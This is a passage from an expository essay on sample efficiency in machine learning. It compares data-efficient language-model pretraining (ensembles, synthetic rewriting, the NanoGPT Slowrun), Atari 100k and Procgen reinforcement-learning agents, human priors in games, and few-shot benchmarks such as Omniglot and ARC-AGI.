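Patel also makes an argument that does not depend on what evolution contributed. Even if pre-training only brings a model level with a newborn child or an educated adult, the model should then need little teaching to learn the next skill, as people do. A programmer can learn another language without a hundred professors, yet AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, even for converting old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice,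 while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

These facts show what companies buy, which may be much more than a model needs. A company that sells a model to millions of users wants it to handle unusual requests reliably too, and may find extra examples cheaper than failures. Repeated attempts at one task also mostly use computation rather than new examples. Only a learning curve for the new skill would show how many examples the model needs.

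Kim and colleagues made such a comparison in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They took a pre-trained model with 3 billion parameters, trained it further on mathematical text and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with repeated passes | 35.8% |
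| The same, averaging eight models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

The eight averaged models did slightly better than one model trained on all 73 billion tokens, which the paper reports as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. This figure is on the high side, because the researchers tuned the settings only for the small dataset. Running the eight models also takes eight times as much computation per answer. Still, a company that followed the usual training method would have overestimated how much text the model needed.

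The experiment also supports Patel. After pre-training, the best system was trained on another 4 billion tokens, twenty times his estimate of all the language a person encounters before adulthood, and it still failed more than half of the problems.

### A child's share of words

In the main track of the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by age twelve or thirteen. A smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers supply a collection of transcribed speech to children, conversations, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles. In 2024 they began letting teams assemble their own within the same limit.

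The score combines several kinds of test. In one, the model must give a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "The keys to the cabinet is here". In another, developers fine-tune the model on tasks that require understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Later rounds added questions about the everyday world.

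A further test is a linguistic version of Goodman's problem. The model learns to sort sentences into two groups from examples that fit two rules equally well. Every sentence in the first group might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while sentences in the second group have neither. The evaluators then test the model on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Whether it sorts them by the verb or by the presence of "the" shows whether its prior favours grammatical or superficial rules. This comes closer than most language tests to measuring whether a learner chooses the broader theory.

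The 2023 winners modified the design of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. Their model's combined score on the challenge was higher than those of models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was a single network trained on the same text both to fill in missing words and to predict the next one. For the grammatical skills in these tests, the gap between children and models is evidently much smaller than a factor of 50,000. The tests don't measure most of the knowledge that larger models get from additional text.

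Many teams tried curricula, which present simple text before difficult text, as parents and schools do, but most of these attempts brought little or no improvement. Adding images also failed in 2024, when no entry in the image track beat the organisers' baseline models. This is only weak evidence against the sensory-data objection, because still pictures with captions are a poor substitute for a child's experience of seeing objects move, handling them and hearing people talk about them at the time.

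The limit on words left teams free to use as much computation as they liked. The first winners trained on their text hundreds of times over, and the 2024 organisers found that scores rose with the computation used in training. A high score in these rounds could therefore reflect either a better method or more computation. For 2025 the organisers capped training at ten passes through the text, which brought the setting closer to childhood, and added a track in which models could learn by interacting with other models.

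### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computation

Kim and colleagues set no limit on computation because the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. They fixed a set of 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be close to Patel's count for a childhood, and looked for the lowest loss a model could reach by training on it.

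The standard recipe repeats the text and enlarges the model. With its best settings it reached a loss of 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model was fitting accidents of its training text. After the researchers strengthened weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, and retuned the other settings for each size, larger models did better again. The results followed

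L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size of the model halves the distance to 3.43, but no single model trained this way should get below that value.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained separately on the same text, did better than single models. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles improved when each member trained for about twice as long, and with half the weight decay, as was best for a single model. Each member then overfits in its own way, and averaging cancels part of the error. The predicted loss for infinitely many members of infinite size was 3.17.

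| Method | Data needed by the standard recipe for the same loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model trained | 2.09 times as much |
| Infinitely large single model, predicted | 2.29 times |
| Best ensemble trained, five models | 3.75 times |
| Infinite ensemble of infinite models, predicted | 5.17 times |

The factor of 5.17 is therefore a prediction about a system that nobody can build, but most of the gain has been achieved in practice, since five models of 1.4 billion parameters reached 3.75. Retuning the settings also helps to answer the question about brain size, because even an infinitely large single model would need only 2.29 times less text than the best standard one.

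One explanation for the success of ensembles is that a learner can often make correct predictions in several ways but tends to settle on one. A classifier might recognise cars by their wheels or headlights, and fail on a photograph that hides the feature it relies on. An ensemble of models that rely on different features covers more cases. If this explanation is right, an ensemble looks more like a collection of partial rules than a theory.

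Results from distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, suggest that a smaller model can keep most of an ensemble's gain. The researchers used an ensemble of eight models, with a loss of 3.32, to generate new text, then trained one model of 300 million parameters from scratch on a mix of this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, against 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters.

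A single model could also train a fresh copy of itself using text it generated. The student's loss was about equal to the predicted limit for an ordinary model of infinite size. The generated text contains no observations beyond the original 200 million tokens, so the gain must come from extracting more information from them. This method is a machine counterpart of replay, and its success is some evidence that ordinary training leaves much of the information in a text unused.

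### Rewriting the text

The same group (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) then tried to get more from 200 million tokens in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, by having a language model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopaedia. Training on the originals and the rephrased versions together lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real data.

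Combining the rewritten text into very long documents, or megadocs, made it more useful. One method joins all the versions of a document and puts the original last, so that the model is trained to predict the detailed text from looser summaries. This raised the factor to 1.64. The other method cuts the original into pieces and inserts a passage of reasoning before each piece to explain how that piece follows from the text so far. This raised the factor to 1.80.

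Rewriting is an inefficient substitute for real text. Rephrasing each document 32 times produces about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens across the collection, which have the same effect as about 96 million additional real tokens, or one real token for every 39 synthetic ones. With inserted reasoning, about 14 synthetic tokens have the effect of one real token.

The data count also leaves out the very large training set behind Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model that rewrote the text. Some of what Llama learned from that set may have passed to the smaller model through explanations and word choices. Kim and colleagues used Llama because a model trained on only 200 million tokens cannot reliably follow instructions. They cite other studies in which models improved by rewriting their own training data, and expect that the method would work without outside help if the original dataset were large enough.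 Until someone shows this at the scale of their experiment, 1.80 measures how well a small model can use limited text with help from a model trained on far more, not how well it can learn from the text alone.

### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition to find data-efficient training methods. Entrants train models on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The name plays on speedruns, which are contests to train a model in the shortest time. Some tracks limit training to fifteen minutes, one hour or two hours on eight graphics processors, but the track of most interest has almost no limit.

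| Date in 2026 | Method | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Average of eight models | 3.264 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before it | 3.126 |
| 19 March | Larger ensemble with repeated layers | 3.045 |
| 23 April | More models and several changes of design | 3.001 |
| June | Snapshots from five long training runs | 2.987 |

In March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble totalling 18 billion parameters had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from looping, in which the network runs some of its middle layers several times before making a prediction. Looping adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text.

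In the June result, *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. During one long training run, they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, and saved a copy of the model each time the rate reached its lowest point. The high rate pushes the model away from its current solution and the low rate lets it settle into another, so one run yields dozens of different models. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. The researchers then used a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the ensemble. Some of the useful copies were mediocre on their own but made up for the errors of others.

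This method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for an ensemble of separately trained models given the same number of passes over the data. It matched that ensemble after 56 passes instead of 256. With 960 passes it reached 2.987, which Mandal and colleagues report as a gain of 12.9 times over the standard model. The count of 100 million excludes the text used to set the weights, though the researchers describe this amount as small.

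The Slowrun's factor of 12.9 can't be compared directly with the 5.17 of Kim and colleagues, because the two groups used different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a recipe that already repeated the text as often as was useful. Q Labs used the standard run of a program called nanochat, which Q Labs describes as a single pass through the text. Repetition alone makes a large difference on so little text. In one of the tests by Mandal and colleagues, the loss fell from 3.80 after one pass to 3.37 after four, with no other change. Some of the Slowrun's reported gain therefore comes from repetition, which was already common practice when text was scarce.

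The amount of computation also rose steeply. The first entry took 47 minutes on eight processors, or about six processor-hours. The April record used the same 100 million tokens but took 68 hours on 32 processors, or about 2,200 processor-hours.

### Better learning or lower loss on similar text

The methods in all these experiments were chosen by their loss on text like the training text, so a lower loss could reflect only a better fit to patterns particular to web pages. Several results suggest that the improvement is at least somewhat broader.

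Kim and colleagues held back three sets of questions until the end, about elementary science and everyday physical tasks. Their best ensemble beat the best standard model on these by an average of 9 percentage points. Mandal and colleagues used the same three sets and found a factor of 16, compared with 12.9 for loss. This factor is imprecise, though. The ordinary ensemble averaged 64.4%, which gave a factor of 12.2, and the final version averaged 66.0%, which gave 16. The standard error on each test was more than a point, so chance could account for much of the 1.6-point difference.

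In the megadoc experiments, the loss on computer science papers fell further than the loss on web text. Scientific papers differ from web pages, and the researchers had not used them to choose any settings. But the papers are also long, which suits a model trained on long documents, and Llama may have added knowledge of such papers.

*Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of the methods. It applied one recipe, with snapshots and looping, to written descriptions of molecules, DNA and crystals. Standard models needed up to 56 times as much data to match the results for molecules, and 24 times as much for DNA and for crystals. On all eight tasks in a benchmark of chemical properties, the fine-tuned molecule model beat an earlier model trained on about 350 times as much data. This is good evidence that the recipe does not exploit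 some peculiarity of English. But each model learned only its own domain, so the results show that the training method applies broadly, not that any one model discovered a broad theory.

A tenfold gain in data efficiency closes only a small part of the gap between a model and a person who has encountered a similar amount of language. The best Slowrun system trained on half as many tokens as Patel estimates for a childhood, and it answered 49% of the elementary science questions correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, since most of the questions have four possible answers.

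### Whether the gains last as datasets grow

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for the standard recipe, the retuned models and the ensembles fell at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, towards similar final levels. If this pattern continues, the gain will stay at about five times as the number of tokens grows. A constant gain like this is weaker evidence for a better learner than a change in the exponent would be.

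*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found a similar result for the number of parameters. Averaging four models lowered the loss by about 0.15 over the range tested but did not make the curve steeper. The exponent was 0.022, close to the 0.024 for single models.

The benefit of repetition and rewriting may shrink with scale. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, and added repeated or paraphrased ones. They extended the Chinchilla formula to

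L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

where D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and η the value of one of these compared with a fresh token. The first repetitions are worth almost as much as new text, but η falls as D′ grows, so the total benefit approaches a ceiling. They express this ceiling as a multiple of the fresh text:

R = K·(D/N)^ρ·N^σ

The fitted exponents for repetition are ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. The two powers of N almost cancel, so the ceiling depends mainly on the amount of fresh text. The table applies the formula to models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla.

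| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Most that endless repetition could add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion | 11 times the fresh text |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4 times |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 times |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 times |

Repeating a small dataset can thus help a great deal, while repeating one of Chinchilla's size would help about as much as adding 60% more text. For paraphrases, the same calculation gives a gain of only about 3% at 7 billion parameters. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the models that Qin and colleagues trained, and the fitted exponents are uncertain. The paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and paraphrases from a better model might help large models more.

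These results are consistent with the steady factor of five. Kim and colleagues compared ensembles with a baseline that also used repetition, so their ratio mostly excludes the benefit of repetition. The Slowrun's factor includes that benefit, so it may shrink on larger datasets even if the advantage of ensembles remains.

Vegesna and colleagues are more optimistic about large scales. They added two terms to Chinchilla's formula, a penalty for overfitting and a benefit from ensembles, and scaled weight decay with model size and the number of passes. Their settings stayed close to the best available at 16 times the computation of the runs they had fitted. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 170,000 times the computation used to train Chinchilla, the formula prescribes an ensemble with well over a quadrillion parameters in total, about 7,000 times as many as Chinchilla's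 rule would. They extrapolated this from far smaller experiments, and nobody has trained such a system.

Progress in ordinary pre-training has come more from better datasets than from better training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public recipes and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in datasets reduced the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These figures measure savings in computation, so they can't be compared directly with those from the Slowrun.

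If the amount of text is fixed, a higher score cannot come from more data, and if everyone trains on the same text, it cannot come from more relevant data either. The Slowrun and the ensemble experiments meet both conditions. BabyLM entries that use their own collections do not, and neither do experiments with megadocs, which are written by a model with its own training data. Contamination is easier to exclude with a small dataset because experimenters can search it for copies of the test items, but repeated competition on one validation set still allows some selection. Extra computation could still explain a higher score unless the rules cap it, and in most of these experiments researchers deliberately used it to make up for missing text.

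## Learning video games with limited play

A language model that trains on limited text learns from sentences that people chose and wrote, whereas a system learning a video game has to work out the rules and what earns points by playing. Experimenters can also measure exactly how much it has played.

### Counting experience in steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, such as points in a game, then repeats the cycle. It needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time. Many agents learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward they expect after taking action a in state s. They keep moving this estimate towards

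r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. DQN, an agent that DeepMind published in 2015, used a neural network to learn these values for dozens of games on the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s.

One cycle is an environment step. Atari agents usually hold each action for four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, so a step lasts a fifteenth of a second. Steps are a cleaner measure of experience than tokens are for a pre-trained model, because a standard agent starts with random parameters and learns everything about the game from steps that the experimenter has counted. The count doesn't measure computation, because an agent can store a step and train on it many times.

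Atari researchers usually allowed agents 200 million frames per game. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, converts this to 38.5 days of continuous play. One later agent used 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play. The professional tester who set the standard human scores practised each game for about two hours. Fan argues that these scores understate what people can do, and proposes human world records as a stricter benchmark.

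### Atari 100k

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, cut the allowance to roughly the tester's two hours. Their benchmark, Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 steps, or 111 minutes, in each of 26 games. A fresh agent learns each game separately. Because games award points on very different scales, researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

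score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and the human tester gets 1. The average over the 26 games depends heavily on a few of them. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 400 points in Breakout, where the tester got 30.5 and random play gets 1.7, so the normalised score is 13.8. In Private Eye the agent got 100 points against the tester's 69,571, a normalised score of 0.001. Breakout and Demon Attack together add a full point to the agent's mean normalised score.

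The median is less sensitive to such extremes, but it hides failures. The same agent had a median of 1.29 even though it scored below 0.3 in nine games. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs of all games.

### What made the agents more efficient

Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, learned a world model, a network that predicted the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and an action. The agent played 6,400 real steps, trained the model on them, practised inside the model, and returned to the real game with its improved policy. It repeated this cycle fifteen times. Because small prediction errors add up, most practice runs began from a real frame and lasted only 50 steps. In total the agent practised for 15.2 million simulated steps, about 150 for every real one.

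The first comparison made world models look more important than they were. In more than half of the games, SimPLe needed less than half as many steps as Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. But *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) found that Rainbow could do about as well as SimPLe just by updating its network more often, with each agent better in 13 games. The retuned Rainbow finished training within a day, while the full version of SimPLe took over three weeks.

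A better world model did eventually bring a large gain. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built EfficientZero on MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent that plans by searching through possible sequences of actions inside a learned model. MuZero's model predicts compact descriptions of future states instead of images, and it learns only from rewards, values and the actions that its search prefers. With two hours of play these signals are too sparse. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

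- They trained the predicted description of the next state to match the description of the frame that actually followed, which gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
- They had the model predict the total reward over several steps. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost.
- They re-evaluated old experience with new searches, because the agent had collected it with a worse policy.

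EfficientZero's median score was 1.09, compared with 0.23 for MuZero under the same limit. Without the first change, EfficientZero's median fell to 0.34. DQN reached a median of 0.96 on these games with 500 times as much play.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) got similar results without planning. Its agent, BBF, used a much larger network than DQN and updated it eight times per step, whereas DQN made one update every four steps. Reusing stored experience this much leads to overfitting, as repeated passes over a small text do. BBF countered this with weight decay and regular resets, which returned the last layers to random values and moved the others halfway there. After each reset, the agent relearned from its stored experience. An extra training task, predicting its own representation of future frames, also helped. Enlarging the network alone had made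 an earlier agent worse.

BBF makes 800,000 updates in two hours of play, while DQN makes about 12.5 million in 38 days. BBF's efficiency therefore does not come simply from making more updates in total, although each of its updates involves a larger network. It learns more from each observation partly because it makes more updates per observation, and partly because the other changes stop this extra training from doing harm.

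Gains since then have been small. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on the benchmark. Three world-model agents, described in *EDELINE* (2025), *Simulus* (2025) and *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), had medians between 0.77 and 0.98. In August 2026, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reported an interquartile mean of 1.070, just above BBF's 1.045. Its agent averages several networks. When it updates its estimates, one network chooses the next action and another estimates that action's value, so an estimate that is too high by chance is less likely to reinforce itself.

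| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| *EDELINE* | 2025 | 1.87 | 0.82 |
| *Simulus* | 2025 | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| Several networks, controlled bootstrapping | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 |

Ensembles help here as they do with limited text. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks and raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96. To save computation, they used two updates per step instead of eight. A single network about as large as all five combined scored only 0.72. The ensemble still took eight times as much computation as a single BBF agent, and it did better in only 15 of the 26 games.

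### Why the same 26 games are not enough

Success on Atari 100k shows that a learning method can master a game quickly, but not that the agent has learned anything broader, because it is tested on the same game it trained on. The agent might play well because it understands how balls bounce, or because its responses happen to work in the situations that game produces. Even an agent with a world model may play well when the model is poor, a problem that *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) addresses.

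The choice of games also favours current methods. Kaiser and colleagues kept only games in which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 steps. Researchers have since spent years tuning agents on the same 26 games, so the agents' designs may reflect the researchers' knowledge of them.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested for this kind of tuning on 29 other Atari games. These games were much harder for BBF, but they were also harder for DQN, and on both sets BBF roughly matched a DQN agent that had played 500 times as long. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more on the new games. Like the stable ranking of image classifiers on rebuilt tests, this is good evidence that the learning method is better in general. However, each BBF agent still learned one game from scratch and could not play any others.

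### Testing on new levels

Evaluators can check whether an agent has learned more than how to handle the situations it trained on by training it on some levels of a game and testing it on others. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI did this with 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the player runs and jumps through an obstacle course. They held back 11 levels for testing. These mostly reuse objects and scenery from the training levels in new layouts.

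An agent may train on the other 47 levels for as long as its developers like. It then plays each test level for a million steps, or 18.5 hours, and continues to learn as it plays. Each attempt earns up to 10,000 points, and the agent's score is the average over all its attempts, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same skill late. The benchmark therefore measures test-time sample efficiency, with the training levels as a source of prior knowledge. For comparison, four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

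| Player | Practice on training levels | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learning method | None | 1,489 |
| JERK, a simple script | None | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | All 47 levels | 2,969 |
| PPO | All 47 levels | 3,128 |
| People | Two hours | 7,438 |

Practice on other levels doubled PPO's score but added only 8% to Rainbow's. PPO practised for hundreds of millions of steps, or months of play, but its test results stopped improving after about 50 million. People played far less and scored more than twice as high as the best agent.

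The script, JERK, shows that a program can score well without using any information from the screen. It tries out button presses and repeats the sequences that earned the most reward. It outscored the version of PPO that had no prior practice, even though the benchmark randomly delays some button presses to make memorised sequences less reliable.

Eleven test levels are few enough for developers to get to know them. Procgen, a set of 16 games from OpenAI, avoids this by generating a new level for every attempt, with a different layout and graphics. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that used these games. Entrants submitted a training program instead of a trained agent. The organisers ran each program for eight million steps per game, on the 16 games and on four more that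 nobody outside the organising team had seen, with one graphics processor and two hours per game. They then tested each resulting agent on 1,000 random levels of the game it had trained on.

Agents could train on any number of levels in the sample-efficiency track, but on only 200 in the generalisation track. Both tracks used the same number of steps, so the difference between an agent's two scores shows how much it depended on variety in its training. A score of 1 is roughly the highest possible.

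| Entry | Unlimited levels | 200 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of both tracks | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| João Schapke | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Microsoft Research team | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Organisers' PPO baseline | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Every finalist did worse with 200 levels than with unlimited levels, and the rankings changed. Schapke's agent fell from second to eighth, while Microsoft's rose from seventh to second. So an agent that learns fast from varied experience can be relatively poor at finding what a small set of levels has in common. Microsoft's team used the same basic method as the baseline, but penalised large parameters and tuned the settings carefully. These changes raised the score by about 80% with unlimited levels and more than doubled it with 200.

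The hidden games fairly test whether a learning method works on games its developers have not seen, but not whether an agent can carry knowledge from one game to another, because each agent trains on the game it will play and new levels keep the same rules. On this scale, the August 2026 agent that slightly surpassed BBF scored 0.40, against 0.33 for PPO, after 25 million steps on 200 levels. Its improvements evidently help beyond Atari, but there is much still to be gained.

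### What people know before they play

People can learn an Atari game in minutes, and Kaiser and colleagues suggested that this is partly because players already know that balls roll and bullets destroy things. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and fetches a key to open a door. Then they changed the game's graphics but kept its rules the same.

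In one version of the game, plain coloured blocks replaced familiar pictures such as keys and ladders. Another version gave objects misleading appearances. Others made objects hard to tell from the background, or made objects of the same kind look different. People finished the original game in about two minutes, but took more than twenty with some of the changes. They were slowed more by losing the general expectations that objects matter and that things which look alike behave alike than by losing the meaning of particular pictures. Most of the changes made little difference to a reinforcement learning agent, which started without such expectations.

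A large part of the human advantage in new games therefore comes from priors. The experiment cannot measure the full effect of priors, because repainting a game does not remove a player's knowledge that games have goals, that buttons move a character, or that trying things out is worthwhile. The experiment also does not show whether people would learn faster than machines if both had the same priors.

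Pre-training can give a machine some of this knowledge. *Odysseus* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a game to a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text. The model needed about half as many samples as a network that started from scratch. The saving is modest, and the sample count excludes the model's pre-training.

### Learning the rules as a program

Researchers can also supply priors by writing them down, as Tsividis, Loula and colleagues did in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). Their agent, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, that some move by themselves or chase others, that contact between objects can trigger events, and that the player wins or loses when certain conditions hold. It expresses its theory of a game as a short program, which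 it can run to predict what will happen.

EMPA learns by Bayes's rule, giving more weight to programs that predicted what it saw. It also plans experiments, moving towards objects it has not touched yet to find out what they do. A game with five kinds of object has 15 possible pairings, including each kind with itself. If one contact shows what a pairing does, EMPA can learn all the interactions from 15 well-chosen contacts. DQN does not represent objects, so it has to relearn the effect of an interaction for each arrangement of the screen that its network does not treat as similar to earlier ones. EMPA's rules also carry over immediately to a new level, because they do not depend on where the objects are.

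On 90 simple Atari-style games, EMPA learned a theory from few observations, within minutes of play and about as efficiently as people. Deep networks, including Rainbow, needed orders of magnitude more steps and often had not solved a game after a million steps.

Much of EMPA's efficiency comes from what Tsividis and colleagues gave it. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions, while the networks had to work from images. More importantly, the 90 games are written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its theories, so the true rules were always among those it could consider. EMPA could fail at a game that depends on something the language cannot express, such as momentum or a hidden timer. It would score lower on Chollet's ratio because of these priors, but they are broad enough to cover 90 games and resemble the expectations about objects and agents that psychologists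 attribute to infants.

Language models can avoid a fixed vocabulary by writing a world model in an ordinary programming language. In *WorldCoder* (2024), Tang, Key and Ellis had a language model write a Python program to predict the results of actions, check it against the agent's experience and revise it when a prediction failed. *PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs, each covering one regularity, and applies them to Atari's Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. *Tycho* (2026) uses written world models in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The best method of maintaining them raised the average score by 9.42 points over the same language model without a world model.

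These agents need little play, but a language model's training data includes text about thousands of games, very likely including Pong. If the model writes down the rules of Pong after a few seconds of play, it may have inferred them from the play or recalled them from training. Testing it on a game that appears nowhere in its training data would rule out recall, though the model would still use what it learned in training about how games work in general.

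If an agent starts with random parameters, fixing the number of steps rules out the possibility that it scored higher because it had already seen more relevant data. This does not hold for EMPA, whose designers wrote its priors, or for agents built on language models. Procgen's hidden games and fresh levels also rule out memorising levels and tuning to particular games as explanations, but Atari 100k rules out neither. Only the competition limits computation, by restricting hardware and training time. On Atari 100k, extra computation could be a cause of almost every gain, and Feigenbaum and colleagues used an eightfold increase in computation to achieve theirs.

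## Learning new characters and grid rules from a few examples

Even the most efficient Atari agents need about two hours of play to learn a game. People can recognise an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once. Two well-known benchmarks test this kind of quick learning by giving a system only a few examples of each new concept, so they measure test-time sample efficiency.

### One drawing of a new character

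*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) tested one-shot learning with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty people drew each character online, and the researchers recorded the movements of the pen as well as the finished image. A system could study 30 of the alphabets before being tested on the other 20.

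In the main test, the learner sees one drawing of a new character and has to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing at random would be wrong 95% of the time.

| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |

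Bayesian program learning, the researchers' own method, treats a character as a short program for drawing it. The program lists the strokes, builds each one from simple movements and specifies how they connect. It also adds random variation to the shape and position of each stroke, as a person's hand does, so running it twice gives two slightly different drawings.

To learn a character from an image, the method works backwards. It traces the lines, tries different ways of drawing them, and keeps the few most probable programs. When a second image arrives, it adjusts the pen movements of each program to match that image as closely as possible, and calculates

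P(new image | old image) ≈ Σ wᵢ × max over θ of [P(new image | θ) × P(θ | ψᵢ)]

Here ψᵢ is one of the candidate programs, wᵢ is its weight, and θ is a particular set of pen movements. The last factor is small if the program would have to distort its strokes in an unusual way. For a capital T, a slightly tilted crossbar reduces this factor only a little. The Greek letter Γ reduces it much more, because its vertical stroke starts at the end of the crossbar rather than in the middle.

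The method can identify unusual distortions because it learned from 19,280 drawings in the 30 background alphabets which movements are common, how strokes usually join and how much people's drawings vary. Its error rate rose to 11.0% without some of this knowledge, and to 14.0% when it did not divide characters into parts.

The comparison with neural networks was not quite equal, because the program learner trained on pen recordings and the networks on images. The researchers had also written the general form of the programs by hand. One example is enough because these priors suit handwriting, but they would be of little use for recognising faces.

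### Why classification was not enough

Besides classifying characters, Lake and his colleagues' program can divide a character into strokes, draw new examples of it, and invent new characters, either freely or in the style of a given alphabet. Judges who tried to tell its new examples from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), the three researchers reviewed what others had done with the dataset. Most of the work was on classification. Reported error rates had fallen a long way, but many groups had made the test easier. They mixed characters from different alphabets, which look less alike, and trained on more characters. They also rotated the training images and counted each rotation as another character. On the original test, a popular method of the time still had an error rate of 13.7%, about the same as the standard network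 in 2015.

Systems improved much less on the other four tasks, and no new system handled all five. A network can classify characters using only a good measure of visual similarity, without representing how people draw them. A learner with something closer to a theory of the character should be able to use it for all five tasks, as people do. The falling error rates were therefore poor evidence of broader learning, though they were good evidence that classifiers had improved.

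### A grid puzzle in words

Each task in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The learner has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, then draw the output for a new input.

Suppose a task shows three input-output pairs, all on black backgrounds. In the first, a red bar of two cells lies above a blue bar of four, and the output is a blue three-by-three square. In the second, a green bar of five cells lies above a yellow bar of three, and the square is green. In the third, a blue bar of two cells lies above a red bar of three, and the square is red. The new input has a horizontal green bar of four cells and a vertical blue bar of six.

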